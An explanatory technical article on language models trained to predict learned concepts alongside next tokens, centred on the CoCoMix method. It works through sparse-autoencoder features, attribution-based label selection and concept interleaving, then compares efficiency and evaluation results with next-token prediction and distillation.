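# Training language models to predict learned concepts alongside tokens: effects on efficiency, interpretability and steering

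## Next-token prediction, hidden states and what counts as a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train nearly all such models on one task, which is to put high probability on the piece that actually follows. Since 2025, several research groups have added a second task, predicting a "concept" that comes either from a model's internal representations or from a library of annotated topics. The predicted concept then feeds back into the computation that produces the text. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from inside a small, already existing model. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model builds its own concept vocabulary during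 training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) starts from topics with written descriptions. The groups have different goals for the extra task and define "concept" differently, but they share most of the underlying machinery.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Write a text as $x^1,\dots,x^N$ and the model, with its parameters $\theta$, as $p_\theta$. In next-token prediction (NTP), the training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

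$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $x^{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $i$. The loss would be zero if the model gave every actual token probability 1. Training repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

Instead of this loss, researchers often report its exponential, which is called perplexity. Suppose the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.00. Their average, the loss, is 1.84, so the perplexity is $e^{1.84}$, or about 6.3. A model that gave equal probability to about six candidates for each token, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. If the last probability doubles to 0.1, perplexity falls to 5.3.

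As baselines, Liu, Song and colleagues trained ordinary versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design that researchers still use as a testbed. The version with 124 million parameters reached a perplexity of 22.0 on web text, and the one with 1.5 billion reached 15.0. That is a drop in loss of about 0.39 for twelve times the parameters, so a gain of a few hundredths from a new training method can be less trivial than it looks. The smaller model scored 44.0 on Wikipedia text, but perplexities are comparable only on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

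### Hidden states and the output layer

The models here are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual design, each layer updates the vector at every position by adding information drawn from that position and earlier ones. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds or thousands of entries and carries information about the token and its context.

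At the top of the stack sits the output layer, which holds one vector $W_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The score, or logit, of a token is the inner product $h^\top W_y$ of its vector with the final hidden state $h$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h^\top W_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h^\top W_{y'})}$$

A model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "the". If the final hidden state is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

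The next-token prediction loss has no term for hidden states, so a vector in a middle layer can take any form that later layers can turn into good probabilities.

### Three things that go by the name of concept

The first usage comes from interpretability research on language models, where a concept is often a feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. An SAE is a separate and much simpler network, which researchers usually train on the hidden states of a finished model. It rewrites each hidden state as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that matters here. An encoder gives every feature a score, a step called TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions of the surviving features, each multiplied by its score:

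$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2$$

The last expression is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the hidden state and its rebuilt copy. As a toy example, suppose hidden states have two entries, the dictionary holds the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), $b$ is zero, $K$ is 1, and the encoder scores each direction by its inner product with $h$. The hidden state (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 4, −3 and 5. Because $K$ is 1, the encoder keeps only the 5, and the decoder rebuilds the state exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The hidden state (3, 3) gets scores of 3, 3, −3 and 4.2, and the decoder rebuilds it as (2.52, 3.36), with a squared error of 0.36. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error across a very large number of hidden states.

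SAEs do not reconstruct the hidden states of real models exactly. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the true hidden states with its reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The features also have no labels, so a person or another language model must describe each one from the passages where it is active. This can create what Gao and colleagues call an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an automated test because the test gave too little weight to the other places where "stop" occurs and the feature is inactive. Madsen and colleagues raise a more basic concern, citing evidence that SAEs with different random starting points find different sets of features in the same model.

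In the second usage, a concept is an entry in a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors, and it stands for several tokens at once. Vector quantisation replaces any vector with the nearest one in the codebook. Liu, Song and colleagues average the hidden states of four neighbouring tokens and quantise the result. Suppose the four hidden states are (2, 0), (4, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 2), with average (3, 1), and the codebook holds (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The squared distances from the average are 10, 2 and 18, so (4, 0) is the match. During training, a codebook loss moves the matched entry towards the vector it replaced, here part of the way from (4, 0) to (3, 1). In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026), this loss updates only the entries, not the hidden states. Both groups split the averaged vector into segments and give each segment its own codebook, so that small codebooks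 can represent many different vectors. Twelve segments with 64 entries each require storing only 768 entries but allow $64^{12}$ combinations, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The procedure doesn't attach a word to any entry, and there is less reason to expect one to fit than with SAE features, since each entry describes one segment of an average over four tokens.

In the third usage, which is closest to the everyday one, a concept is a topic or quality that a person would recognise, such as Mediterranean cuisine, ranked-choice ballot counting or sarcasm. Madsen and colleagues define it as a variable paired with a card. The model computes with the variable, and an experimenter can change it to alter the output. The card gives the human reader a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. The team writes the cards before the model exists and then trains the model to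 fit them. Of the three kinds, only labelled concepts are readable by construction. The label can still be incomplete, because a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, a failure known as leakage.

### Steering and distillation

Two techniques recur in the experiments on all these designs. The first, steering, changes a model's output by strengthening or weakening an internal concept while the model runs. The simplest way to do this is to add a multiple of the concept's direction to a hidden state. In the cat-and-dog example, adding (0, 2) changes the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2, 3) and raises the probability of "dog" from 24% to 71%. In a real model, one direction affects the probabilities of thousands of tokens at once, and later layers can amplify or partly undo an edit made in a middle layer.

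Knowledge distillation trains a new model, the student, to match an existing model's whole probability distribution over the next token, usually alongside the ordinary token loss. If the existing model, the teacher, gives 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", that distribution provides more information than the single word that came next in the text. Distillation is an important comparison for any method that takes its concepts from an already trained model, because such a method also has a teacher, and that might explain its whole advantage over plain NTP.

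### Ordinary training already produces features

Concept-like features appear even when nobody trains for them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how they form in two models from the Pythia family, whose developers published snapshots of the weights throughout training. It uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that takes the hidden states of many snapshots as input together. All snapshots share one list of feature activations, but each has its own decoder. A sparsity penalty pushes a feature's decoder vector towards zero length at any snapshot where the feature does not exist, so the vector's length over time shows how the feature develops.

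Ge and colleagues studied 32 training snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000, of models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random initial weights and later faded, but most began to form around step 1,000. The loss had already dropped steeply by then, nearly all of it because the models had learned how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur. Simple features tended to form first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on wider context, or that detect a repeated sequence and help to continue it, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order was looser for features in general. When a language model graded 100 of them for complexity, the grades had a correlation of only 0.309 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a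 tenth of the variation.

The features also affect performance. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun further back, removing tens of features disrupted the smaller model's performance, and keeping only tens of features recovered it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are simple, and the models all come from one family.

Other studies of Pythia snapshots broadly agree. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) distinguished features for particular tokens from features for groups of related tokens, and followed individual features as they changed from one kind to the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a shift from features that detect specific tokens (such as the fragment "-ans" in "vans") towards features that detect abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. This shift continued after the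 model's accuracy had stopped improving. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) finds that what a feature responds to settles early, but its effect on the model's predictions keeps changing through most of training. Knowing when a feature is active may therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

Why should predicting tokens produce such features at all? Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a theoretical answer. (This is Yuhang Liu; the codebook paper is by Yuliang Liu.) They treat concepts as hidden variables $z$, such as tense, topic or sentiment, that generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. If the context affects the next token only through these variables, then

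$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

and a model that predicts $y$ well has in effect to work out $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of each setting of the concepts given the text so far. If "walked" has probability 0.2 in a past-tense passage and 0.01 in a present-tense one, and the context makes past tense 90% likely, the right prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.18. Their theorem goes further and gives the form in which the final hidden state $f(x)$ holds this information:

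$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b$$

In words, the hidden state is roughly a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts.

The theorem requires that the output vectors be varied enough, that no single token shift the probabilities of the concepts too much, and that the context almost completely determine the concepts. The last condition is the most demanding. It is plausible for the tense of a long passage but much less so for the topic after three words. The theorem also does not show how to undo the mixture. Many different unmixings fit the same hidden states, so Liu, Gao and colleagues also have to assume that few concepts are active at once. On 27 pairs of texts that differ in one concept, their method tracks separately estimated concept probabilities somewhat better than SAEs do, with correlations of about 0.70 to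 0.80 for the best variant against 0.60 to 0.70. But they derive those estimates from the same theorem, so the comparison favours their method. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, its advantage was not statistically significant.

### Why add a concept target

Token prediction already yields features, but the case for adding a second target is that the token loss supervises them only indirectly, rewarding a feature only as far as it improves the probability of the next token. The Intern-NCP Team call the resulting abstractions an "indirect byproduct". Tack and colleagues point out that many tokens are words like "the" and "a", so a model needs a great deal of text before it learns anything conceptual. Liu, Song and colleagues argue that a target spanning several tokens is harder and makes fuller use of a large model's capacity. Madsen and colleagues object that next-token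 prediction never requires a model's representations to divide into units that a person can read, so people who look for such units afterwards have no guarantee of finding the ones the model uses. Unlike the other arguments, which are about learning faster or better, this one would hold even if next-token prediction were perfectly efficient.

Each design raises two questions that need different evidence: whether predicting concepts makes training more efficient, and whether it gives people a usable way to inspect and control the model. A codebook that no one can read might still reduce the amount of training data needed, and a model with a label on every concept might need more data than an ordinary one. Even a design that needs less data may not need less computation, because the parts that predict concepts also take computation.

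## Predicting sparse-autoencoder features: the steps of Continuous Concept Mixing

Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix) trains a new language model to predict concepts taken from a small, already trained one. The method first appeared in a Meta preprint in February 2025, and Tack and colleagues published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The small model, called the concept model, supplies four sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features as labels for every position in the training text. The new model predicts those labels at an intermediate layer, compresses its predictions into a single vector and inserts that vector among its hidden states. Its remaining layers then predict the next token from the longer sequence.

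### Extracting features from GPT-2

Tack and colleagues use the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the concept model. It has 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states. The model processes the training text, and a TopK SAE that Gao and colleagues had trained and released takes the hidden state at layer 6 as input. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which TopK keeps 32 at each position. Below, $c_t^{\text{pre}}$ stands for the encoder's scores at position $t$ before TopK (the pre-activations), $c_t$ for the activations after it, and $D(c_t)$ for the hidden state that the decoder rebuilds from $c_t$.

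The new models use GPT-2's tokenizer, so they split a text into the same tokens as GPT-2, and a label from position $t$ in GPT-2 applies directly to position $t$ in the new model. Nothing else about the two models has to match, because only a list of feature numbers passes between them. The largest model that Tack and colleagues trained this way has 1.38 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as GPT-2.

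### Choosing labels by attribution

SAE features respond to the text so far, much of which has little bearing on the next token. After "The central bank raised interest", features for finance and for news reports might both be strongly active, but knowing that the passage is from a news report barely helps predict "rates". Tack and colleagues therefore rank features by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one affects the probability of the actual next token.

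To get the score at position $t$, the procedure puts the SAE's rebuilt hidden state $D(c_t)$ in place of the real one at that position, keeps the earlier hidden states, and runs the upper half of GPT-2. The result is a probability for the actual next token, and its negative logarithm is GPT-2's loss at this position. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing slopes in a neural network, then gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each feature's activation rose slightly. The score is the gradient times the pre-activation:

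$$a_t = c_t^{\text{pre}} \odot \nabla_{c_t}\big[-\log f_{\text{con}}(x_{t+1} \mid D(c_t), h_{<t})\big]$$

In this formula $f_{\text{con}}$ is the part of GPT-2 above layer 6, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers feature by feature.

For an active feature, the product approximates the effect on the loss of removing that feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.6 for each unit of activation. Setting the feature to zero should then raise the loss by about 1.2. This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant down to zero, which is only roughly true for a change of that size. The approximation is fast because one backward pass gives the slope for every feature, while removing features one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each.

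As written, the sign of the score conflicts with Tack and colleagues' description of the method as making use of helpful concepts. When a feature makes the correct token more likely, raising it lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative. With a positive activation, its score is negative too. Yet the preprint takes the features with the highest scores as labels. Read literally, this selects the features that most reduce the probability GPT-2 assigns to the correct next token. The most likely explanation is a slip in notation. If the gradient is that of the log-probability itself, without the minus, every score changes sign and the helpful features rank highest. Another possibility is that the method ranks scores by absolute size, which would fit the preprint's description of attribution as a measure of "influence" and would select helpful and harmful features alike. The quality of the trained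 models can't show which ranking was used, because all three depend on the actual next token and so produce labels that carry some information about it.

It is also unclear which activation the score should use. The preprint multiplies by the pre-activation, $c_t^{\text{pre}}$, so that features TopK has set to zero can still become labels. An online summary of the conference version by Tack and colleagues gives the formula with the same minus sign but uses $c_t$, the activation after TopK, so only the 32 active features can have a nonzero score. The method may have changed, or the summary may have simplified the notation. The training code linked in the preprint should show which formula the experiments used.

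Readers would also need to check the code to see how the gradients for a whole passage are computed. A feature at one position influences GPT-2's predictions at all later positions, but the formula includes only its effect on the next token. One backward pass over the summed loss of a passage would mix all these effects. Following the formula exactly would take a separate pass for each position, which is much slower.

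### One position by hand

To see how much these choices matter, suppose the SAE has only six features, TopK keeps four of them, and the method takes two labels instead of four. The text is "The central bank raised interest" and the next token is "rates". The numbers are invented, as are the feature names, since real SAE features are unnamed.

| Feature | Pre-activation | Kept by TopK | Gradient of the loss | Score as printed | Score with sign reversed |
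|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance | 5.0 | yes | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| News reports | 4.0 | yes | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hobbies and curiosity | 3.0 | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| The phrase "interest rate" | 2.0 | yes | −0.60 | −1.20 | 1.20 |
| Plural nouns | 1.0 | no | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sport | −1.5 | no | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Ranking by activation alone would make "finance" and "news reports" the labels. Attribution with the sign reversed selects the "interest rate" phrase and "plural nouns", which point much more specifically to "rates". "Plural nouns" is a label only because the formula uses pre-activations. With activations after TopK, its score would be zero and "finance" would replace it. With the sign as printed, the top label would be "hobbies and curiosity", which relates to the wrong sense of "interest".

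The "sport" row shows a drawback of using pre-activations. Sport has a negative pre-activation, and increasing it would make "rates" less likely. The two signs cancel, so the feature gets a positive reversed score of 0.30 even though it contributes nothing to the rebuilt hidden state. With four labels, as in the real method, sport would be the fourth. The formula doesn't prevent this, and how often it happens among 32,768 features depends on how many have strongly negative pre-activations. The version with activations after TopK avoids the problem.

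### Predicting the labels

The new model predicts the labels from its own hidden state $h_t$. In the smallest model, which has 69 million parameters and 8 layers, the prediction takes place at layer 4. In the two larger models, with 24 layers each, it takes place at layer 6. A linear head $M$, which is a single matrix multiplication, turns the hidden state into one logit per feature, $z_t = M(h_t)$. The concept loss is the average cross-entropy over the set of labels $\mathcal{I}$:

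$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{K_{\text{attr}}}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} -\log q_i$$

$K_{\text{attr}}$ is the number of labels, which Tack and colleagues set to 4. The probabilities $q_i$ come from a softmax over the logits, as in the token output layer. All four labels count equally, regardless of their attribution scores, and the new model never has to predict how active a feature is in GPT-2.

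In the example, suppose the head gives the six features logits of 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 and −1, in the order of the table. The exponentials add up to 15.19, so the "interest rate" phrase gets a probability of 7.39 / 15.19, or 0.49, and "plural nouns" gets 2.72 / 15.19, or 0.18. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.72 and 1.72, and the concept loss is their average, 1.22.

Training then adjusts each logit using the gradient of this loss, which is the feature's current probability minus its target share. The target is one half for each of the two labels and zero for every other feature. The "interest rate" feature is almost at its target, so its logit hardly changes. "Plural nouns" is 0.32 below its target, so its logit increases the most. The logit for "finance" goes down even though the passage is about finance, because the head is learning which features matter for the next token,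 and "finance" isn't one of the labels here.

This loss can't reach zero when there is more than one label, because the labels have to share a total probability of 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the labels' probabilities, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. With four labels, the average is at most 1/4, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log\,(q_1q_2q_3q_4)^{1/4} \;\ge\; -\log\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4}{4} \;\ge\; \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

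The loss reaches this floor of 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) only when the head gives each of the four labels exactly 25% and every other feature nothing. With two labels, as in the example, the floor is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the loss of 1.22 is 0.53 above it. A head that spread its probability evenly over all 32,768 features would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4. A loss of 2 on four labels is a far better result than it would be if the floor were zero. The floor is above zero because the labels compete for probability in one softmax. A separate yes-or-no prediction for each feature could in principle have a loss of zero.

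In practice the loss can't get as low as 1.39, because the labels depend on the next token, which isn't yet in the new model's input. Suppose a text has two equally likely continuations, and the four labels for one don't overlap with the four labels for the other. The head then minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the eight features a probability of 1/8, for a loss of $\ln 8$, or 2.08. Predicting the labels well requires predicting what comes next, so the concept task is partly a coarser version of next-token prediction.

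### Compressing the predictions into a vector

The next step turns the logits into something that the later layers can use. TopK keeps the largest logits and sets the others to zero, and a learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn the surviving logits into a vector of the same length as a hidden state:

$$\hat{c}_t = W\,\text{TopK}(z_t) + b$$

Each feature has its own column in $W$, so the result is a weighted sum of the columns for the kept features. The preprint's count of the parameters in use implies that 32 logits are kept, which is also the number of active features in the SAE. The head therefore passes on 32 predictions per position, although it trains on four labels.

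In the example, suppose TopK keeps three logits, which are 2 for the "interest rate" phrase, 1 for "finance" and 1 for "plural nouns". If their columns are (0.5, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and $b$ is zero, then

$$\hat{c}_t = 2\,(0.5,\,1) + 1\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(-1,\,2) = (1,\,4)$$

Tack and colleagues call this vector a "continuous concept". The targets in the concept loss are discrete, since a feature either is or isn't a label, but the vector can vary smoothly with the model's confidence in each feature. "Finance" contributes to it although it was not a label. In both training and use, the later layers receive the model's predictions, including mistaken ones. The true labels enter only the loss. If they went into the sequence during training, they would reveal information about the next token, since GPT-2's attribution scores depend on that token. The model would also come to depend on information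 that it doesn't have when it writes new text.

The concept loss does not fully determine the vector. Adding 1 to all six logits leaves every softmax probability, and therefore the concept loss, unchanged. But the three kept logits become 3, 2 and 2, and the vector changes from (1, 4) to (1.5, 7). Only the token loss controls the overall level of the logits, so that level could come to carry information unrelated to which concepts are present.

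### Interleaving concepts with hidden states

The new model places each compressed vector next to the hidden state that it came from, and the layers above the insertion point receive the sequence

$$(h_1, \hat{c}_1, h_2, \hat{c}_2, \dots, h_t, \hat{c}_t)$$

A passage of 1,024 tokens, the maximum in these experiments, becomes a sequence of 2,048 vectors in the upper four of the smallest model's eight layers and the upper 18 of the larger models' 24. Most of the computation in those layers is proportional to the number of positions, so it doubles too. Attention, which lets each position gather information from earlier ones, compares positions in pairs, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples.

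A simpler way to use the prediction would be to add it to the hidden state, so that $h_t$ becomes $h_t + \hat{c}_t$ and the sequence keeps its length. Researchers commonly steer finished models like this. Tack and colleagues tried it and found that interleaving gave better results. Attention offers a plausible reason. When a later position gathers information from position $s$, it multiplies the vector there by a value matrix $V$ and by an attention weight that depends on how well the two positions match. Leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply to vectors between operations, position $s$ contributes

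$$\text{added: } \alpha\,V(h_s + \hat{c}_s) \qquad\qquad \text{interleaved: } \alpha\,V h_s + \beta\,V\hat{c}_s$$

With addition, a single weight $\alpha$ applies to the token and the concept together. With interleaving, each has its own weight, so a later position can give one a large weight and the other a weight near zero. Suppose $h_s$ is (3, 1), $\hat{c}_s$ is the (1, 4) from the example, and $V$ leaves vectors unchanged. Weights of 0.1 on the token and 0.6 on the concept contribute (0.9, 2.5). Addition combines the two vectors into (4, 5), which no single weight can scale to (0.9, 2.5).

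A concept vector starts out containing only concepts, but from the first layer after insertion, the model mixes in information from earlier positions, as it does at any other position. The logits $z_t$ therefore show what the model predicted at the point of insertion, but not what that position holds ten layers later. The additional positions also give the model more computation per token whatever they contain, so a fair test of the concepts has to include a model with blank positions in the same places.

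The order within each pair determines whether the token's position can use the concept. In the sequence above, the hidden state $h_t$ comes before $\hat{c}_t$ and can't use it, so a prediction that uses $\hat{c}_t$ has to come from the concept's own position. Elsewhere the preprint describes the vector as going "in front of" the token. If that is the real order, the token's position can use the concept directly.

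### The combined loss

For each position, the training objective adds the two losses:

$$-\log f(x_{t+1} \mid h_{\le t}, \hat{c}_{\le t}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the upper part of the new model. Tack and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. If the model in the example gives "rates" a probability of 0.4, the token loss is 0.92, the weighted concept loss is 0.12, and the total is 1.04.

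The concept loss directly trains only the head and the layers below it. The layers above and the compression matrix $W$ learn to use concepts only as far as this improves token prediction. Tack and colleagues found that in the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the columns in $W$ had shrunk close to zero, so the later layers get almost no information about those features even when the head predicts them. They suggest that this lets a larger model benefit from a weaker concept model, by ignoring the features that don't help.

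The gradient of the token loss reaches every part of the new model. It flows back through the inserted vector to the logits that TopK kept, and from there to the head and the lower layers. If distorting a logit would improve next-token prediction, the token loss trains the head to distort it, and only the concept loss counteracts this. A higher $\lambda$ should keep the logits closer to GPT-2's features, but may make token prediction worse.

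### What remains after training

GPT-2, the SAE and the attribution scores serve only to produce labels, so the finished model runs without them. The labels depend only on the text and the already trained networks, so a developer could compute them once, store them and reuse them for several training runs. A feature number between 0 and 32,767 takes 15 bits, so four labels per token need 7.5 bytes, or about 1.5 terabytes for the 200 billion training tokens of the main experiments.

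The model keeps the head, the TopK step and the compression matrix after training. For each new token, it runs its lower layers, predicts logits for all 32,768 features, compresses the top ones into a vector, and passes both the hidden state and the vector through the upper layers. The longer sequence therefore adds computation during generation as well as training. This design also lets users inspect the concepts, and steer the model through their logits, while it generates text.

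The smallest model's hidden states have 512 entries, so its head has 512 × 32,768 weights, or 16.8 million. That is about a quarter of the 69 million parameters the model uses for each token. In the largest model, the head's share is about 5%. The compression matrix has as many weights as the head, but each position uses only the 32 columns for the kept features, and the official parameter counts include only those columns. The smallest model therefore stores nearly 17 million more weights than its official count includes.

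Interpreting the predictions also requires descriptions of the features, which have to come from GPT-2's SAE. The concept loss links logit 500 in the new model to feature 500 in that SAE. If the head predicts a feature poorly, a description that was accurate for GPT-2 may not fit what the new model's logit responds to.

### Learning concepts without an existing model

CoCoMix takes all its concepts from an already trained model. The new model can learn much that GPT-2 never did, but its concept labels are limited to what one SAE extracted from one layer of GPT-2. As a next step, Tack and colleagues propose learning the concepts during pretraining instead of distilling them from another model. They also suggest different rules for selecting labels, such as leaving out concepts that are unsafe or contribute to bias. The model could still learn an omitted concept, though, because the token loss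 would reward learning it wherever it helps predict the training text.

CoCoMix takes its concepts from a model that is already trained, which avoids the problems of learning them from scratch. At the beginning of training, a new model's hidden states are close to random, so features extracted from them would make poor targets. Ge and colleagues found that features in the Pythia models take time to form, so the targets would have to develop along with the model that predicts them. The model might also settle on concepts that are easy to predict but of little use, which can't happen when the labels come from a fixed external source.

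## What Continuous Concept Mixing saves in tokens and costs in compute

Tack and colleagues report that a 1.38-billion-parameter model trained with CoCoMix needed 21.5% fewer tokens than an ordinary model of the same size to reach the same perplexity. But CoCoMix also inserts an extra vector for every token, which raises the computation per token by roughly two-thirds at this size. The largest model therefore seems to have used more compute overall, despite needing fewer training tokens. The trade-off is better for the smallest model.

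### The 200-billion-token runs

The main experiment compares CoCoMix with plain next-token prediction (NTP) in models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters. Every model trains on 200 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. CoCoMix has an extra concept head, so Tack and colleagues widen the NTP baseline's hidden states so that both models use the same number of parameters per token. At the smallest size, the hidden states have a width of 512 for CoCoMix and 624 for the baseline.

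The evaluation of Continuous Concept Mixing measures perplexity on held-out OpenWebText pages, on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, and on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word when that word is hard to guess from the final sentence alone. It measures accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science.

CoCoMix had lower perplexity than the baseline at all three sizes and did better on most of the tests. The largest CoCoMix model reached the baseline's validation perplexity after roughly 157 billion tokens, about 43 billion fewer than the baseline needed.

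This figure may understate the saving. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, declines over the run to a tenth of its maximum, and the last part of that decline usually improves a model noticeably. The baseline had completed this decline, but the CoCoMix run's learning rate at 157 billion tokens was still about twice its final value. A CoCoMix run planned to stop at 157 billion tokens would probably have ended with a lower perplexity than the baseline.

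However, the 43 billion tokens saved probably include repeated text. The usual release of OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer. If Tack and colleagues used that release, their models went through it more than twenty times, and CoCoMix saved about five passes. Adding concepts as a second target could help more on repeated text than on fresh text, because the model has less left to learn from the token loss on text it has already seen, but these runs can't establish whether it does.

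Tack and colleagues also point out that the advantage grows as training continues. Some growth is expected if the advantage is measured in tokens, because the loss curve flattens over time and the same difference in loss corresponds to more and more tokens.

### Comparison with distillation at 20 billion tokens

CoCoMix takes its labels from GPT-2, so it should do better than simply imitating GPT-2. To test this, Tack and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens with NTP, with CoCoMix, and with knowledge distillation from the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The distilled models minimize the token loss plus 0.1 times a penalty for departing from GPT-2's probabilities. The accuracy rows average the five multiple-choice tests, and the other rows are perplexities.

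| Size | Measure | NTP | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 69M | OpenWebText | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 69M | LAMBADA | 107.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 69M | WikiText-103 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 69M | Average perplexity | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 69M | Average accuracy (%) | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| 386M | OpenWebText | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 386M | LAMBADA | 26.3 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| 386M | WikiText-103 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
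| 386M | Average perplexity | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 386M | Average accuracy (%) | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| 1.38B | OpenWebText | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.38B | LAMBADA | 16.6 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| 1.38B | WikiText-103 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 1.38B | Average perplexity | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.38B | Average accuracy (%) | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |

CoCoMix has the best averages at every size, but at 69 million parameters distillation does nearly as well. The difference is larger at 386 million, where CoCoMix lowers average perplexity by 2.8 and distillation lowers it by 0.8. At 1.38 billion, distillation hardly changes perplexity.

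Most of the improvement in average perplexity comes from LAMBADA. At 386 million parameters, CoCoMix gains 8.2 points over NTP across the three texts, and LAMBADA accounts for 7.0 of them. On WikiText-103, CoCoMix and distillation are level at both larger sizes. The gains on OpenWebText are small but steady, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 points from the smallest model to the largest, or 0.024, 0.025 and 0.028 in loss. LAMBADA is a plausible place for concepts to help, since its answers depend on what the whole passage is about, but an average of raw perplexities mostly reflects whichever text changes the most.

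The accuracy gains are harder to trust. At 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix's average accuracy is one percentage point higher than NTP's, and three-fifths of that gain comes from WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two nouns a sentence refers to. CoCoMix scores 53.0% on WinoGrande and NTP scores 50.0%, the score expected from guessing. The standard validation set has 1,267 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Without WinoGrande, the averages are 48.4% for NTP, 48.3% for distillation and 48.9% for CoCoMix.

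The preprint gives one result per model and does not report how results vary across random seeds, so readers cannot tell whether a half-point lead would recur in a second run. The OpenWebText result is more convincing because the gain is nearly the same size in all three models.

### Why a weaker model's features can help

The largest model that learned from GPT-2's features has about eleven times as many parameters as GPT-2. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and CoCoMix differs most from distillation in this setting. Tack and colleagues found that distilled models fell behind ordinary ones partway through training, as the distilled models surpassed their teacher.

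The distillation loss explains why this can happen. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context, $q$ the teacher's distribution and $m$ the student's. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \big(p(y)+\lambda\,q(y)\big)\log m(y)$$

and the student that minimizes it is

$$m(y)=\frac{p(y)+\lambda\,q(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

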